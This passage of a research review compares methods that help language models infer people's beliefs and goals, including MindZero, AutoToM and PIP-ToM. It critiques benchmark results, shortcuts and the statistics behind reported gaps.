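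Without the entropy bonus, the reward for the same two hypotheses would be −3.09 with the Bayesian split and −2.81 with all the probability on the first. The model would therefore learn to put all the probability on its best guess, even when the evidence is weak.

Training uses GRPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The model writes 32 responses to each situation, and training makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

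The formula doesn't use the person's true goal, so the training needs recordings of behaviour but no labels for mental states. This matters outside a simulator, where nobody records what a person wanted at each moment. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) takes the more usual approach and rewards a model for matching the correct answers. In one version, the model gets an extra reward if it correctly identifies whose mind the question is about at every layer of a nested belief. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to improve how language models predict what a character will do, which they often get wrong even when they correctly identify what the character saw and believes.

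### Who scores the hypotheses

In the gridworld experiments, a planner calculates the likelihood of the actions, and all goals have the same prior. In the household experiments, Qwen3-235B, an open-weight language model with 235 billion parameters, estimates both the likelihood and the prior, using prompts similar to AutoToM's.

The household prior discourages the model from always proposing a goal that includes every object in the flat. The model could get a high likelihood this way, because such a goal makes almost any action look sensible. Qwen3-235B gives that goal a low prior, as it does to the goal of putting an apple in the dishwasher.

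The phrase "zero annotations" in the paper's title is accurate for mental states, but in the household experiments, the small model learns about people from the judgments of a much larger one. In effect, the training compresses inverse planning by Qwen3-235B into a model with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

Each task has its own training data:

| Task | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Gridworld questions | 2,400 questions from 800 episodes | 300 questions from 100 episodes |
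| Gridworld assistance | 1,000 episodes | 20 episodes |
| MMToM-QA | 4,866 examples from 953 episodes | 600 questions |
| Household assistance | 20 episodes (968 timesteps) | 16 episodes |

MindZero's training examples for MMToM-QA come from the benchmark's training videos, which Jin and colleagues had made for BIP-ALM. Zhang and colleagues turned these into two-option questions to match the test's format. For questions about goals, they paired an object the person had seen with one the person hadn't. MindZero was therefore trained on the same kind of question about the same kind of simulated person as in the test, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 answered without such training.

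### The household questions

All methods received the same fused text for MMToM-QA, so differences in vision can't affect the comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Thinking" refers to a model's reasoning mode.

| Model | Prompted | Prompted, thinking | ThoughtTracing | AutoToM | MindZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 34.8 | – | 43.5 | 51.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42.8 | 45.0 | 54.5 | 54.7 | 72.7 |
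| Llama 3.1 8B | 41.3 | – | 44.3 | 54.0 | 76.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 54.5 | 54.0 | 59.8 | 67.5 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.0 | 73.5 | 68.0 | 76.5 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.2 | – | 72.3 | 80.2 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60.8 | – | – | – | – |

MindZero more than doubled the smallest model's score, from 34.8% to 77.8%. That is also 10 points higher than AutoToM's score with Qwen3-235B, the model that scored MindZero's hypotheses during training. The paper doesn't test why, but it may be because every mistake Qwen makes on a question affects AutoToM's answer, while MindZero learns from thousands of examples, over which Qwen's random mistakes partly cancel out.

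The result is less striking next to BIP-ALM, which scored 76.7% in 2024 with a finetuned 7B model. But MindZero reached about the same accuracy without labels for beliefs and goals or a separate Bayesian calculation for each question. Both learned from the benchmark's own simulated people, and both scored well below the human 93%.

A high score on MMToM-QA is also possible with very little understanding of people. In *UserHarness*, Qian, Liu and Ji (2026) wrote a set of rules that answered 91.3% of the questions correctly without a language model. They refined the rules using the test questions but not the answers, so the rules may rely on regularities in how the benchmark's program generates questions. MindZero may have learned some of the same regularities from the training videos. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it on the other four benchmarks in the AutoToM experiments, so it is unclear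 how much of what it learned would carry over to an unfamiliar kind of story.

MindZero's clearest advantage is that it needs less computation per question. Zhang and colleagues estimate computation as 2 × the number of active parameters × the number of tokens. By this estimate, MindZero needs 4.4 trillion operations per question with the 3B model and 12.9 trillion with the 8B model. With the 8B model, AutoToM needs 136 trillion and ThoughtTracing 572 trillion. Training MindZero, however, took four GPUs, plus four more to run Qwen3-235B in the household experiments, so it would save no computation for a user with only a few questions.

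### How the gap changed from 2025 to 2026

On MMToM-QA, AutoToM had raised GPT-4o's score by 39 points, from 44.0% to 83.0%. It raises GPT-5.2's score by 11.5 points, from 65.0% to 76.5%, and Gemini 3 Flash's by 13.0 points, from 67.2% to 80.2%.

Most of this change comes from the prompted models improving. When prompted directly, GPT-5.2 scored 21.0 points higher than GPT-4o, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 23.2 points higher. But AutoToM also scored 6.5 points lower with GPT-5.2 than with GPT-4o, and 2.8 points lower with Gemini 3 Flash. The 2.8-point drop could be due to chance, but the 6.5-point drop probably isn't. Zhang and colleagues used AutoToM's original code and prompts, which its developers had tested mainly with GPT-4o, so the prompts may suit that model best.

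The 39-point gap also depends on which version of the AutoToM paper one uses. In the first, from February 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported 75.5% on MMToM-QA, which would make the gap 31.5 points. By either figure, the gap has shrunk by more than half.

The same-backend gaps of 12 to 16 points for the three small models don't mean much. AutoToM raised Llama 3.2 3B from 34.8% to 51.0%, but random guessing would score about 50%. When a small model's output was in the wrong format, Zhang and colleagues had AutoToM treat all the answers as equally likely, which pulls its score towards 50%. The 13-point gain for Qwen3-235B, from 54.5% to 67.5%, is real.

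ThoughtTracing, which gets the final answer from the language model instead of calculating it, raised GPT-5.2's score by 3.0 points and Gemini 3 Flash's by 5.1. GPT-5.2 scored higher in its own thinking mode (73.5%) than with ThoughtTracing (68.0%).

That thinking mode is also the hardest comparison for AutoToM, because it gives the same language model more time to reason without any explicit model of the person. AutoToM beats it by 3.0 points, with 459 correct answers to 441.

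If the two scores came from separate sets of 600 questions, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.765 × 0.235 ÷ 600 + 0.735 × 0.265 ÷ 600), or 2.5 points. The 95% interval would run from about −2 to +8 points, so the 3-point lead would be within sampling error.

Both methods answered the same questions, though, so a paired test is more appropriate. It uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. A lead of 18 answers would be significant if there were about 80 such questions or fewer. If the two methods' mistakes were unrelated, there would be about 225. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many there were.

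Another comparison on the same 600 questions gives an idea of how uncertain such leads are. Liao and colleagues calculated intervals for the lead of their hybrid, PIP-ToM, over AutoToM, resampling whole videos because questions about the same video aren't independent. The lead was 19.2 points with Qwen3-VL-8B (interval 13.4 to 24.9) and 24.7 points with InternVL3.5-8B (interval 20.2 to 29.3). These intervals extend roughly 5 points on either side, so a lead of 3 points could easily be chance, while one of 11.5 or 13.0 probably isn't.

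Thinking didn't help Qwen3-235B, which used 33 times as much computation in its thinking mode and scored 54.0%, half a point lower than without thinking. AutoToM raised its score to 67.5% with about a seventh of the computation of thinking mode. So explicit inverse planning clearly beat long reasoning for this model, but not for GPT-5.2. Zhang and colleagues didn't report separate thinking and non-thinking scores for Gemini 3 Flash, so its 13-point gap might also shrink in a stricter comparison.

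Other evaluations from 2026 show how much such gaps depend on the set-up. In Liao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 scored 73.8% when prompted directly and 95.5% with PIP-ToM, a gap of 21.7 points. The gap was 51 points with GPT-4o, so it too has shrunk by more than half. Nearly all of the remaining gap is on questions about goals, where GPT-5.4 is weak when prompted directly but scores 91.3% with PIP-ToM. Zhang and colleagues give only overall scores, so we can't tell whether GPT-5.2 had the same weakness.

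GPT-5.4 scored 48.7% when Qian and colleagues prompted it directly with the text-only version of the benchmark. It scored 63.3% when they told it to assume each answer in turn and look for contradictions, and 97.8% with their rule-based system. The same model's direct score differs by 25 points between two papers. The change from 2025 to 2026 is large enough to hold up despite this kind of variation, but the exact size of any one gap isn't very informative.

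### Questions about a grid

The second set of questions is set on a 10-by-10 grid with up to 20 obstacles and eight coloured objects. A simulated person wants to put two of the objects next to each other. Each question gives part of the person's path and asks which object they will pick up, which two objects they want to bring together, or where they will put the object they are holding. Each question has two answer options.

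In one of the paper's examples, a person wants to put something next to a purple star, and the candidates are a yellow star and a red star. The person starts 7 steps from the yellow star and 5 from the red one, ignoring any obstacles. After they go left, down, down and left again, the yellow star is 3 steps away and the red one is still 5, so the person is probably heading for the yellow star.

| Model | Prompted | Prompted, thinking | ThoughtTracing | AutoToM | MindZero |
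|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 37.7 | 42.7 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 95.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 43.3 | 44.7 | 56.7 | 52.3 | 92.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 39.3 | 44.3 | 53.0 | 44.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.7 | 50.7 | 57.3 | 57.3 | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68.0 | – | 64.0 | 47.0 | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.7 | – | – | – | – |

On 300 questions, guessing would score between about 44% and 56% in 95% of cases. Gemini 3 Flash scored 68.0% alone, well above chance, but 47.0% with AutoToM, which is no better than guessing. Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 83.7%, higher than either hybrid with any backend. But on MMToM-QA it scored lower than both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, so the ranking of prompted models also depends on the task.

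These comparisons are less clean than those on MMToM-QA because the methods received different inputs. The prompted models and MindZero received a picture of the grid with the person's path. AutoToM and ThoughtTracing can't process pictures, so they received a transcript with the coordinates of every object, the list of moves and a map made of text characters. The transcript probably helped, since GPT-5.2 had done much better with text than with images in the Stanford AI Lab's test of spatial understanding. No one prompted the models directly with the transcript, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.2 scored at chance because it misread the picture or because it couldn't infer the goal.

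But the transcript contains everything needed for the answer, so a lack of information can't explain AutoToM's failure. The example with the stars suggests another reason. The person's last step, to the left, brings them closer to both stars, so it provides almost no evidence. Only the two earlier steps down distinguish between the stars, because they lead towards the yellow one and away from the red one. AutoToM works backwards from the last step, so if the language model misjudges that step and favours one star by more than about 2 to 1, AutoToM may stop before it reaches the earlier steps.

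It also has to use a language model to estimate how likely a step is, although calculating distances would be more sensible. CLIPS and LIRAS do this calculation with a planner, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test a hybrid that has one. Eight objects form only 28 pairs, so a planner could compute the exact posterior over all the goals. The training reward already used a planner for the likelihood. Running that planner on the test questions would have shown how much accuracy, if any, MindZero loses by being faster.

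MindZero scored 95.0% and 92.3%, so a small model can learn this inference very well. The simulated person in the test also follows a shortest-path planner, so the reward was probably close to an ideal model of that person. An AI assistant in a real home would rarely have such an accurate reward to learn from.

### Helping in real time

In the assistance tasks, the helper has no answer options and must update its guess at every step. Zhang and colleagues left out AutoToM and ThoughtTracing because they were too slow, and ran the large models with thinking turned off for the same reason. The new comparison of hybrids with prompted models therefore covers only the question-answering tasks.

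The results are percentages. In the gridworld, the 4B and 8B models are versions of Qwen3-VL. In the household, the 4B model is Qwen3, and the other small models are versions of Llama.

| Source of the goal guesses | Gridworld speedup | Household speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Random goal | 0.0 | −2.2 |
| 3B model, prompted | – | 2.3 |
| 4B model, prompted | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 8B model, prompted | −0.1 | 1.7 |
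| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 1.0 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.0 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, prompted | 0.0 | 17.7 |
| MindZero, 3B | – | 4.3 |
| MindZero, 4B | 23.0 | 19.1 |
| MindZero, 8B | 24.5 | 17.4 |

In the gridworld, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash didn't speed the person up at all. According to Zhang and colleagues, the models' guesses changed so often that the helper kept turning around and never picked up an object before the task ended. A helper can therefore score zero even if some of its guesses are right. The pictures showed the person's whole path so far, so the models had the earlier evidence but didn't use it to keep their guesses stable. A simple rule making the helper stick with a goal for a few steps might have raised their scores, but the experiment didn't test one.

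Unlike these models, MindZero was also told in its prompt that the person always picks up the object closest to their starting position first, and it had to list the two objects of each goal in that order. The rule is true of the simulated person, and it is directly useful to the helper, which tries to predict which object the person will take and fetches the other one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this gave MindZero a stronger spatial bias than the prompts for the untrained models. Those models might have done better with the same rule, so the gap of about 24 points can't be attributed to the training alone.

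The household task is the benchmark on which AutoToM achieved a 27.7% speedup with GPT-4o. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable, because the episodes are different and the random helper scored −2.2% this time, down from 6.3%. MindZero proposes and weights goals in one pass, but on this task Sequential Monte Carlo still tracks the hypotheses from step to step, as it did in the AutoToM experiment, so part of the Bayesian inference happens outside the model.

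MindZero with Qwen3 4B had the highest speedup, 19.1%, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 17.7%. With only 16 test episodes, each run three times, a difference of 1.4 points is too small to show which is better. The paper also describes the training and test flats as different, but its appendix lists one flat in both sets.

A good score on the questions didn't guarantee useful help. The 3B model had the best MindZero score on MMToM-QA but a speedup of just 4.3%. It couldn't write its goals in the required format, so Zhang and colleagues first finetuned it on output from the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. They suspect that it also learned that model's poor guesses. The 4B model had the lowest MindZero score on the questions but gave the most help.

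Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler versions of the 4B household helper. Without the prior, its speedup fell from 19.1% to 17.0%. It fell to 10.3% when the model could propose only one goal at a time, and to 5.2% without the entropy bonus. The last result fits the calculation with the plates, in which a reward without the bonus favours certainty over accuracy. A helper that is certain after one or two actions often starts fetching the wrong things.

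### Twelve people and four chores

In the CLIPS and AutoToM experiments, the helper assisted a simulated person. For MindZero, 12 Johns Hopkins University students controlled the main character and did four chores in a simulated flat. They worked alone or with a helper that got its goals from the untrained Qwen3 4B, from MindZero based on the same model, or from Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the average number of steps.

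| Chore | Alone | Qwen3 4B | MindZero | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 56 | 51 | 50 |
| B | 47 | 58 | 44 | 39 |
| C | 47 | 43 | 41 | 44 |
| D | 114 | 119 | 97 | 91 |
| Average speedup | – | 2.6% | 19.7% | 23.4% |

The untrained model slowed people down on two of the four chores. MindZero helped on all four and did better than the untrained model on each, so the effect of the training carried over from simulated people to real ones. The chores still took place in a simulator and were the kinds MindZero had trained on.

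Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.7 points higher than MindZero, but the difference wasn't significant (reported p = 0.24). That p-value matches a one-sided test on the averages for the four chores. A two-sided test on the same averages gives about 0.49. The reported standard errors also match a calculation from four averages, not from 12 people.

With so little data, the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the two are equally good. On the four averages, the 95% interval for Gemini's lead runs from about −11 to +19 points. In their conference slides, Zhang and colleagues write that MindZero "obtains the best speedup" with both simulated and real people, but Gemini had the best average with real people. The study supports their more modest description of MindZero as competitive with strong commercial models at a much lower cost. An assistant based on a 4B model could also run on a computer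 in the person's home, without sending a record of everything the person does to an outside company.

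## How reasoning models perform without an explicit agent model

In the MindZero experiments, GPT-5.2 came within three points of AutoToM just by reasoning for longer, while reasoning did not improve Qwen3-235B's score. Newer studies examine more closely whether longer reasoning fixes the mistakes that hybrid methods were built to avoid, such as reporting where an object really is when the question is about a belief, or concluding that Mary wants the chips she has just left in the cabinet.

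### Five matched pairs

Gong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question*, compared five reasoning models with non-reasoning models from the same families. The two Qwen3 pairs best isolate the effect of thinking because each uses a single set of weights with thinking turned on or off, while the models in the other pairs also differ in their training.

The study used three benchmarks, Hi-ToM, ToMATO and ToMBench. It used the full version of Hi-ToM, with all 15 answer options. ToMATO consists of conversations between role-playing language models, with questions about what a speaker believes, wants, feels, intends or knows. ToMBench covers a similar range with short stories. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers, first for the non-reasoning model, then for the reasoning model.

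| Pair | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o3 | 60.7 → 74.7 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 79.7 → 81.8 |
| GPT-4o, o4-mini | 60.7 → 54.7 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 79.7 → 80.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 69.4 → 54.9 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 76.3 → 80.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off and on | 55.8 → 48.1 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 67.4 → 72.9 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 58.6 → 68.0 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 75.4 → 77.5 |

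Each reasoning model scored higher than its non-reasoning counterpart on ToMBench and lower on ToMATO, usually by a few points. The differences on Hi-ToM were larger and varied in direction. All five reasoning models did better than their counterparts on Hi-ToM questions with one layer of belief. With four layers, o3 still scored higher than GPT-4o, 46.7% to 38.3%, but DeepSeek-R1 scored only 19.6% against 60.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

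Thinking also changed which questions a model got right. Of the 240 questions with four layers, Qwen3-32B answered 58 correctly in both modes, 49 only with thinking and 39 only without. Picking the better mode for each question would have given 146 correct answers, or 61%, compared with 45% for thinking alone.

### Long answers and offered options

DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM were mostly very long, with a peak at 8,000 to 10,000 characters. When Gong and colleagues raised o3's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, its Hi-ToM score fell from 83.8% to 69.3%, while its scores on the other two benchmarks hardly changed. Cutting off Qwen3-8B's thinking early and making it answer raised its score from 48.1% to 70.6%. In a further test, stopping a model when it was about to write "wait" for the third time raised the score of a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's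 output from 57.1% to 70.1%, but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B.

The researchers conclude that too much deliberation leads models away from correct first impressions, but a limit on answer length could explain much of the pattern more simply. They limited answers to 2,048 tokens wherever they could, which is roughly 8,000 to 10,000 characters of English. Many of R1's long wrong answers may therefore have been cut off before the model made its choice. This would affect the most deeply nested questions the most, and it would also explain why forcing an early answer helped so much.

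Moderate reasoning helped. With a chain-of-thought prompt, DeepSeek-V3 scored 72.3% on Hi-ToM and Qwen3-32B, with its thinking mode off, scored 64.7%, both higher than their scores in the table.

Removing the 15 answer options raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 54.9% to 69.1% and that of Qwen3-8B with thinking from 48.1% to 62.9%. Without thinking, Qwen3-8B fell from 55.7% to 51.0%. In the written reasoning, Gong and colleagues saw models looking for reasons to pick an option instead of working through the story. Going through 15 options also uses tokens, so the length limit may have contributed here too.

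### Shortcuts that training rewards

DeepSeek-V3 scored 65.0% on Hi-ToM questions with one layer of belief and 60.8% on those with four, a suspiciously small drop given that four layers should be much harder to follow. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* suggests a possible reason. It reports that a single rule answers 95% of Hi-ToM questions, and 99% of those with three or four layers: give the object's location when the first person named in the question leaves the room.

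In one Hi-ToM story, Sophia puts a pepper in a blue bottle while four other people are in the room, and then leaves. Lily later moves the pepper to a pantry, and Alexander moves it to a suitcase. If the question is where Sophia thinks Lily thinks Lucas thinks the pepper is, the answer is the blue bottle. A reader can find it by noting where the pepper was when Sophia left, without considering Lily or Lucas. Nobody has checked whether DeepSeek-V3 uses a similar shortcut. If it does, its lead over R1 is little evidence of which model reasons better about beliefs.

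The same study checked eight benchmarks for such rules. A language model proposed rules after seeing a sample of questions, and the researchers tested each rule on other questions from the same benchmark. They also looked for associations between the wording of the options and the right answer. They found shortcuts in Hi-ToM, ToMi, FANToM and ExploreToM. In FANToM, for example, an option containing "does not provide" is always wrong. In ExploreToM, a set of generated stories, if a question asks for a room, naming the only or most prominent room in the story is right 98% of the time.

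Some of these rules are not real shortcuts. One rule for ToMi is to name the object's last location if the question asks where it "really" is, which is what the question means. The audit can also miss shortcuts, since it found none in MMToM-QA, which Qian and colleagues' more elaborate rules had largely solved.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on ExploreToM to see what training on shortcuts does. The reward depended only on the final answer and its format, so a shortcut that reached the right answer got the same reward as a correct inference. Reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised the 7B model's score on ExploreToM from 62.0% to 94.3% but lowered its score on Hi-ToM from 43.6% to 35.3%. Supervised finetuning, which trains the model directly on the right answers, had nearly the same effect. In one example, when asked what Nathan thinks Emma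 thinks Jack thinks, the trained model worked out what Jack had seen and answered with that, ignoring Nathan and Emma.

Training worked much better on benchmarks that had passed the audit. The table shows the percentage of questions that 7B models answered correctly. For MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM, the model was a version that accepts images.

| Method | OpenToM | MMToM-QA | MuMA-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
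| Prompted | 46.4 | 45.0 | 43.3 |
| AutoToM | 56.9 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
| Supervised finetuning | 83.1 | 74.3 | 75.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with reasoning | 89.1 | 83.3 | 81.1 |

OpenToM is a benchmark of stories about where people think objects are and how they feel about others' actions. Reinforcement learning without written reasoning scored 78.7% on it, so written reasoning added about 10 points. With training, a small model that reasons in words can therefore do far better than AutoToM running on a model of the same size.

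AutoToM had no training examples, while the trained models learned from 80% of the questions in MMToM-QA and MuMA-ToM and were tested on the rest. The split was random, and many MMToM-QA questions share a video. Unless the researchers kept each video's questions on the same side of the split, many test questions were about videos the models had already seen in training.

### Small changes to the question

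Researchers worried about shortcuts long before these training experiments. In a well-known test story, a person finds an opaque bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and should believe that it contains chocolate. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in 2023, so that the person could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 had passed the original test but often failed to account for how this changed the person's belief. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) describes another of Ullman's changes, in which someone the person trusts tells them that the bag contains popcorn. Some models still answered "chocolate".

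Newer models may have seen Ullman's examples in training, so *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* used a new task for each kind of change. It found that reasoning models were consistently more robust to these changes and to different prompts. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled because Claude was the only model whose thinking the researchers could turn off completely. The other comparisons are between different models.

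Looking inside a model can also help show whether it has only memorised familiar stories. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) did this in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, mainly with Qwen2.5-14B, which is not a reasoning model. They found a group of attention heads (the components that pass information between words) that track whether a representation, such as a belief or a photograph, differs from the current state of the world. This suggests that the model succeeds on false-belief stories partly through a general ability to detect mismatches, which would be more useful in an unfamiliar story than a memorised answer. Sahin and colleagues leave open whether the model also has a mechanism specific to beliefs.

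*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* also tested its trained 7B models on altered questions. GPT-5 changed a few words in each story, for example "like" to "dislike", so that a different answer became correct. On OpenToM, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 66.0% for the model trained with supervised finetuning, but only from 89.1% to 81.2% for the model trained with reinforcement learning and reasoning. On ToMATO, accuracy fell by 14 and 5 points, respectively.

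These averages also set a minimum for how often a model changed its answer when it should have. If a model gets 89.1% of the original questions and 81.2% of the altered ones right, it got both versions right in at least 89.1 + 81.2 − 100 = 70.3% of cases, or 79% of the questions it first answered correctly. For supervised finetuning, the minimum is 59%. For the untrained model, which scored 45% and 46%, it is zero, so its stable average doesn't show that it changed its answers when it should have.

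### Answering a question about a belief and acting on it

A model can correctly answer a question about someone's belief and still fail to use that answer when it acts. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, tested both answering and acting in the same tasks. Two or more AI agents, usually three, share a simulated home. Each can enter only some of the rooms, has private information and can send only a few messages. For instance, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it.

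The functional score is the share of attempts in which the agents complete the task. For the literal score, each agent answers questions at the end about what another agent knows, such as what state that agent thinks the fridge is in. The researchers rejected tasks that agents couldn't complete even when every agent had all the information, so that failures weren't just due to trouble moving around or handling objects.

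An AI agent wrote the tasks, using earlier tasks as examples. Tasks that language models had failed made up 80% of the examples for the standard set and 90% for the hard set. The table gives average scores for single attempts, in per cent.

| Model | Standard: functional | Standard: literal | Hard: functional | Hard: literal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 39.2 | 27.5 | 6.7 | 63.3 |
| Gemini Flash | 42.5 | 27.5 | 4.2 | 42.5 |
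| GPT-5.4 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 3.3 | 44.2 |
| o3 | 12.5 | 34.2 | 5.0 | 52.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 44.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8 | 21.7 | 3.3 | 31.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 36.7 |

On the hard set, no model completed any task in all three attempts, although the models averaged 45.0% on the questions about beliefs. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what their partners know without being able to act on it.

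The standard set doesn't show this gap. The averages are almost equal, at 18.7% for acting and 19.1% for answering, and five of the seven models did at least as well at acting as at answering. On the hard set, acting became much harder while the questions about beliefs became easier, so the size of the gap depends heavily on how the tasks were made. The sample also seems smaller than the 150 tasks per set that the paper reports, because all the percentages fit 40 tasks. With 40 tasks, a model with a 5% chance of completing each one would still have about a one-in-eight chance of scoring zero.

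The researchers examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to poor handling of who knew what. In one case, an agent knew the right cabinet but told its partners only after they had put the object on the wrong one and used up their messages. In another, an agent opened the fridge as required but never told the partners who needed to know. An agent that infers beliefs correctly must still decide when to speak and whom to tell, so a hybrid would need a planner for these decisions too. The study didn't test such a hybrid.

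Other tests show that some models can act on what others know. In *Beyond Sally-Anne*, Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model try to choose the same word from a list of four without communicating. Each copy had a profession. One word suited the first copy's profession, one suited the second's, one was loosely related to both, and one was a common word unrelated to either.

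If both players know both professions, they should choose the word related to both. If only the first player knows the other's profession, both should choose the word related to the second player's profession. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose correctly almost every time in these two conditions, but most of the other 13 models did so only 20% to 30% of the time in the second. If neither player knows the other's profession, they should choose the unrelated word. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro had trouble with this unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Prompting models to reason step by step reduced lucky matches, but only the most capable models coordinated better as a result. The test used only ten word lists, so small differences mean little.

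In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to plan and act to give another agent a particular belief. The reported differences imply that GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the tasks that involved a false belief, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Limiting the evidence to what a person could know

PIP-ToM, the hybrid by Liao and colleagues, is designed to prevent one of the mistakes in these studies, which is to use information that the person never had. It calculates scores for the possible answers in much the same way as AutoToM, but an event can affect a score only if it meets three conditions:

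- The person whose view matters must have seen or heard the event, or caused it.
- The source must be suitable. If Jessica says that a magazine is in the cabinet, this is evidence of what she said, but it doesn't establish where the magazine is.
- The event must be relevant to the mental state in the question.

The program multiplies the language model's score by a factor for each piece of evidence that meets the conditions:

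adjusted score = the smaller of 1 and (original score × factor 1 × factor 2 × …)

Missing or unclear evidence gets a factor of 1 and changes nothing.

Suppose Jessica has seen the magazine on the table but sends Kevin to the cabinet. Suppose also that, because her tone is helpful, the language model wrongly scores her words higher for helping (0.6) than for hindering (0.5). With equal priors, the probability that she wants to hinder is 0.45. PIP-ToM then compares her words with what she knows. If it multiplies the helping score by 0.15 and the hindering score by 1.3, both within the range it uses for such evidence, the scores become 0.09 and 0.65, and the probability rises to 0.88. The result isn't a true posterior because the factors are rules of thumb, not likelihoods.

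The separate record for each person matters most when something happens that the person doesn't see. In the test with 50 adapted Hi-ToM scenes, PIP-ToM answered 99% of the belief questions correctly when the character didn't see the object being moved. Without the records, it scored 22%, and all 78 of its wrong answers gave the object's real location.

The next table gives percentages of correct answers. It includes PDDL-Mind, a method that translates the story into a formal planning language and checks each change to the scene. Liao and colleagues classify it as a state-tracking method, separate from model-based methods such as AutoToM. They took many of the older scores from earlier papers but ran GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash themselves.

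| Method | MMToM-QA: beliefs | MMToM-QA: goals | MuMA-ToM | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 55.7 | 32.3 | 63.6 | 50.0 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 98.0 | 49.7 | 85.4 | 87.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, prompted | 96.0 | 57.0 | – | 92.0 |
| PDDL-Mind with GPT-4o | 91.0 | 85.7 | 88.0 | – |
| AutoToM with GPT-4o | 96.7 | 69.3 | 81.4 | 72.5 |
| PIP-ToM with GPT-4o | 99.7 | 90.3 | 92.6 | 95.0 |
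| PIP-ToM with GPT-5.4 | 99.7 | 91.3 | 94.6 | 95.5 |
| PIP-ToM with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100.0 | 91.0 | – | 97.5 |
| Humans | 97.5 | 88.5 | 93.5 | – |

The newer models have largely caught up on beliefs. On Hi-ToM, PIP-ToM added 45 points to GPT-4o's score but only 8.5 to GPT-5.4's and 5.5 to Gemini 3.5 Flash's. Even with four layers of belief, Gemini scored 87.5% when prompted directly. Gemini was tested on the shorter stories with fewer options, so its score isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek-R1's 19.6%, but it shows no sign of a general collapse on deeply nested beliefs. PIP-ToM's 95.0% with GPT-4o is also less impressive because a one-line rule does as well on the full benchmark.

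On goals, however, Gemini 3.5 Flash has much the same weakness as GPT-5.4, and PIP-ToM raised its score by 34 points. PDDL-Mind scored 85.7% with GPT-4o without Bayesian inverse planning, which suggests that an accurate record of events provides much of the benefit. PIP-ToM's score on goals with GPT-4o fell from 90.3% to 76.0% without the records and to 70.5% without the factors and the rules for applying them.

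Most of Gemini's trouble with goals comes from questions like the one about Mary and the chips. It answered only 2 of these 75 questions correctly, the same number as GPT-4 in 2024, but averaged 75% on the other three types of goal question. With PIP-ToM, it answered 74 of the 75 correctly. As with GPT-4V, a score so far below chance suggests that the model is following a misleading rule, and more reasoning with the same rule wouldn't necessarily correct its answers.

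The newest models in these studies are GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None of the studies includes GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4, so they can't show whether the current generation still makes this mistake.

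## What the experiments share and where they differ

A hybrid can outscore a prompted model for reasons largely unrelated to Bayes' rule. The table compares the main experiments. Gaps are in percentage points, except those marked r, which are differences in correlation with human ratings (NIPE and LIRAS) or with an exact Bayesian model (LAIP). For CLIPS, the gap is the difference in the probability assigned to the true goal.

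| Hybrid and task | Hybrid's input | Prompted model's input | Backend | Source of the candidates | Prompted baseline | Gap | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS, gem puzzle | Exact map, all moves, instruction | Final frame, instruction | curie | Researchers | GPT-4V | +45 | 30 |
| BIP-ALM, MMToM-QA | Video with simulator's labels, text | Eight frames, text | LLaMA 2 7B, finetuned | Answer options | GPT-4V | +32.7 | 600 |
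| BIP-ALM, MMToM-QA | Text | Text | LLaMA 2 7B, not finetuned | Answer options | LLaMA 2 7B | +10.2 | 600 |
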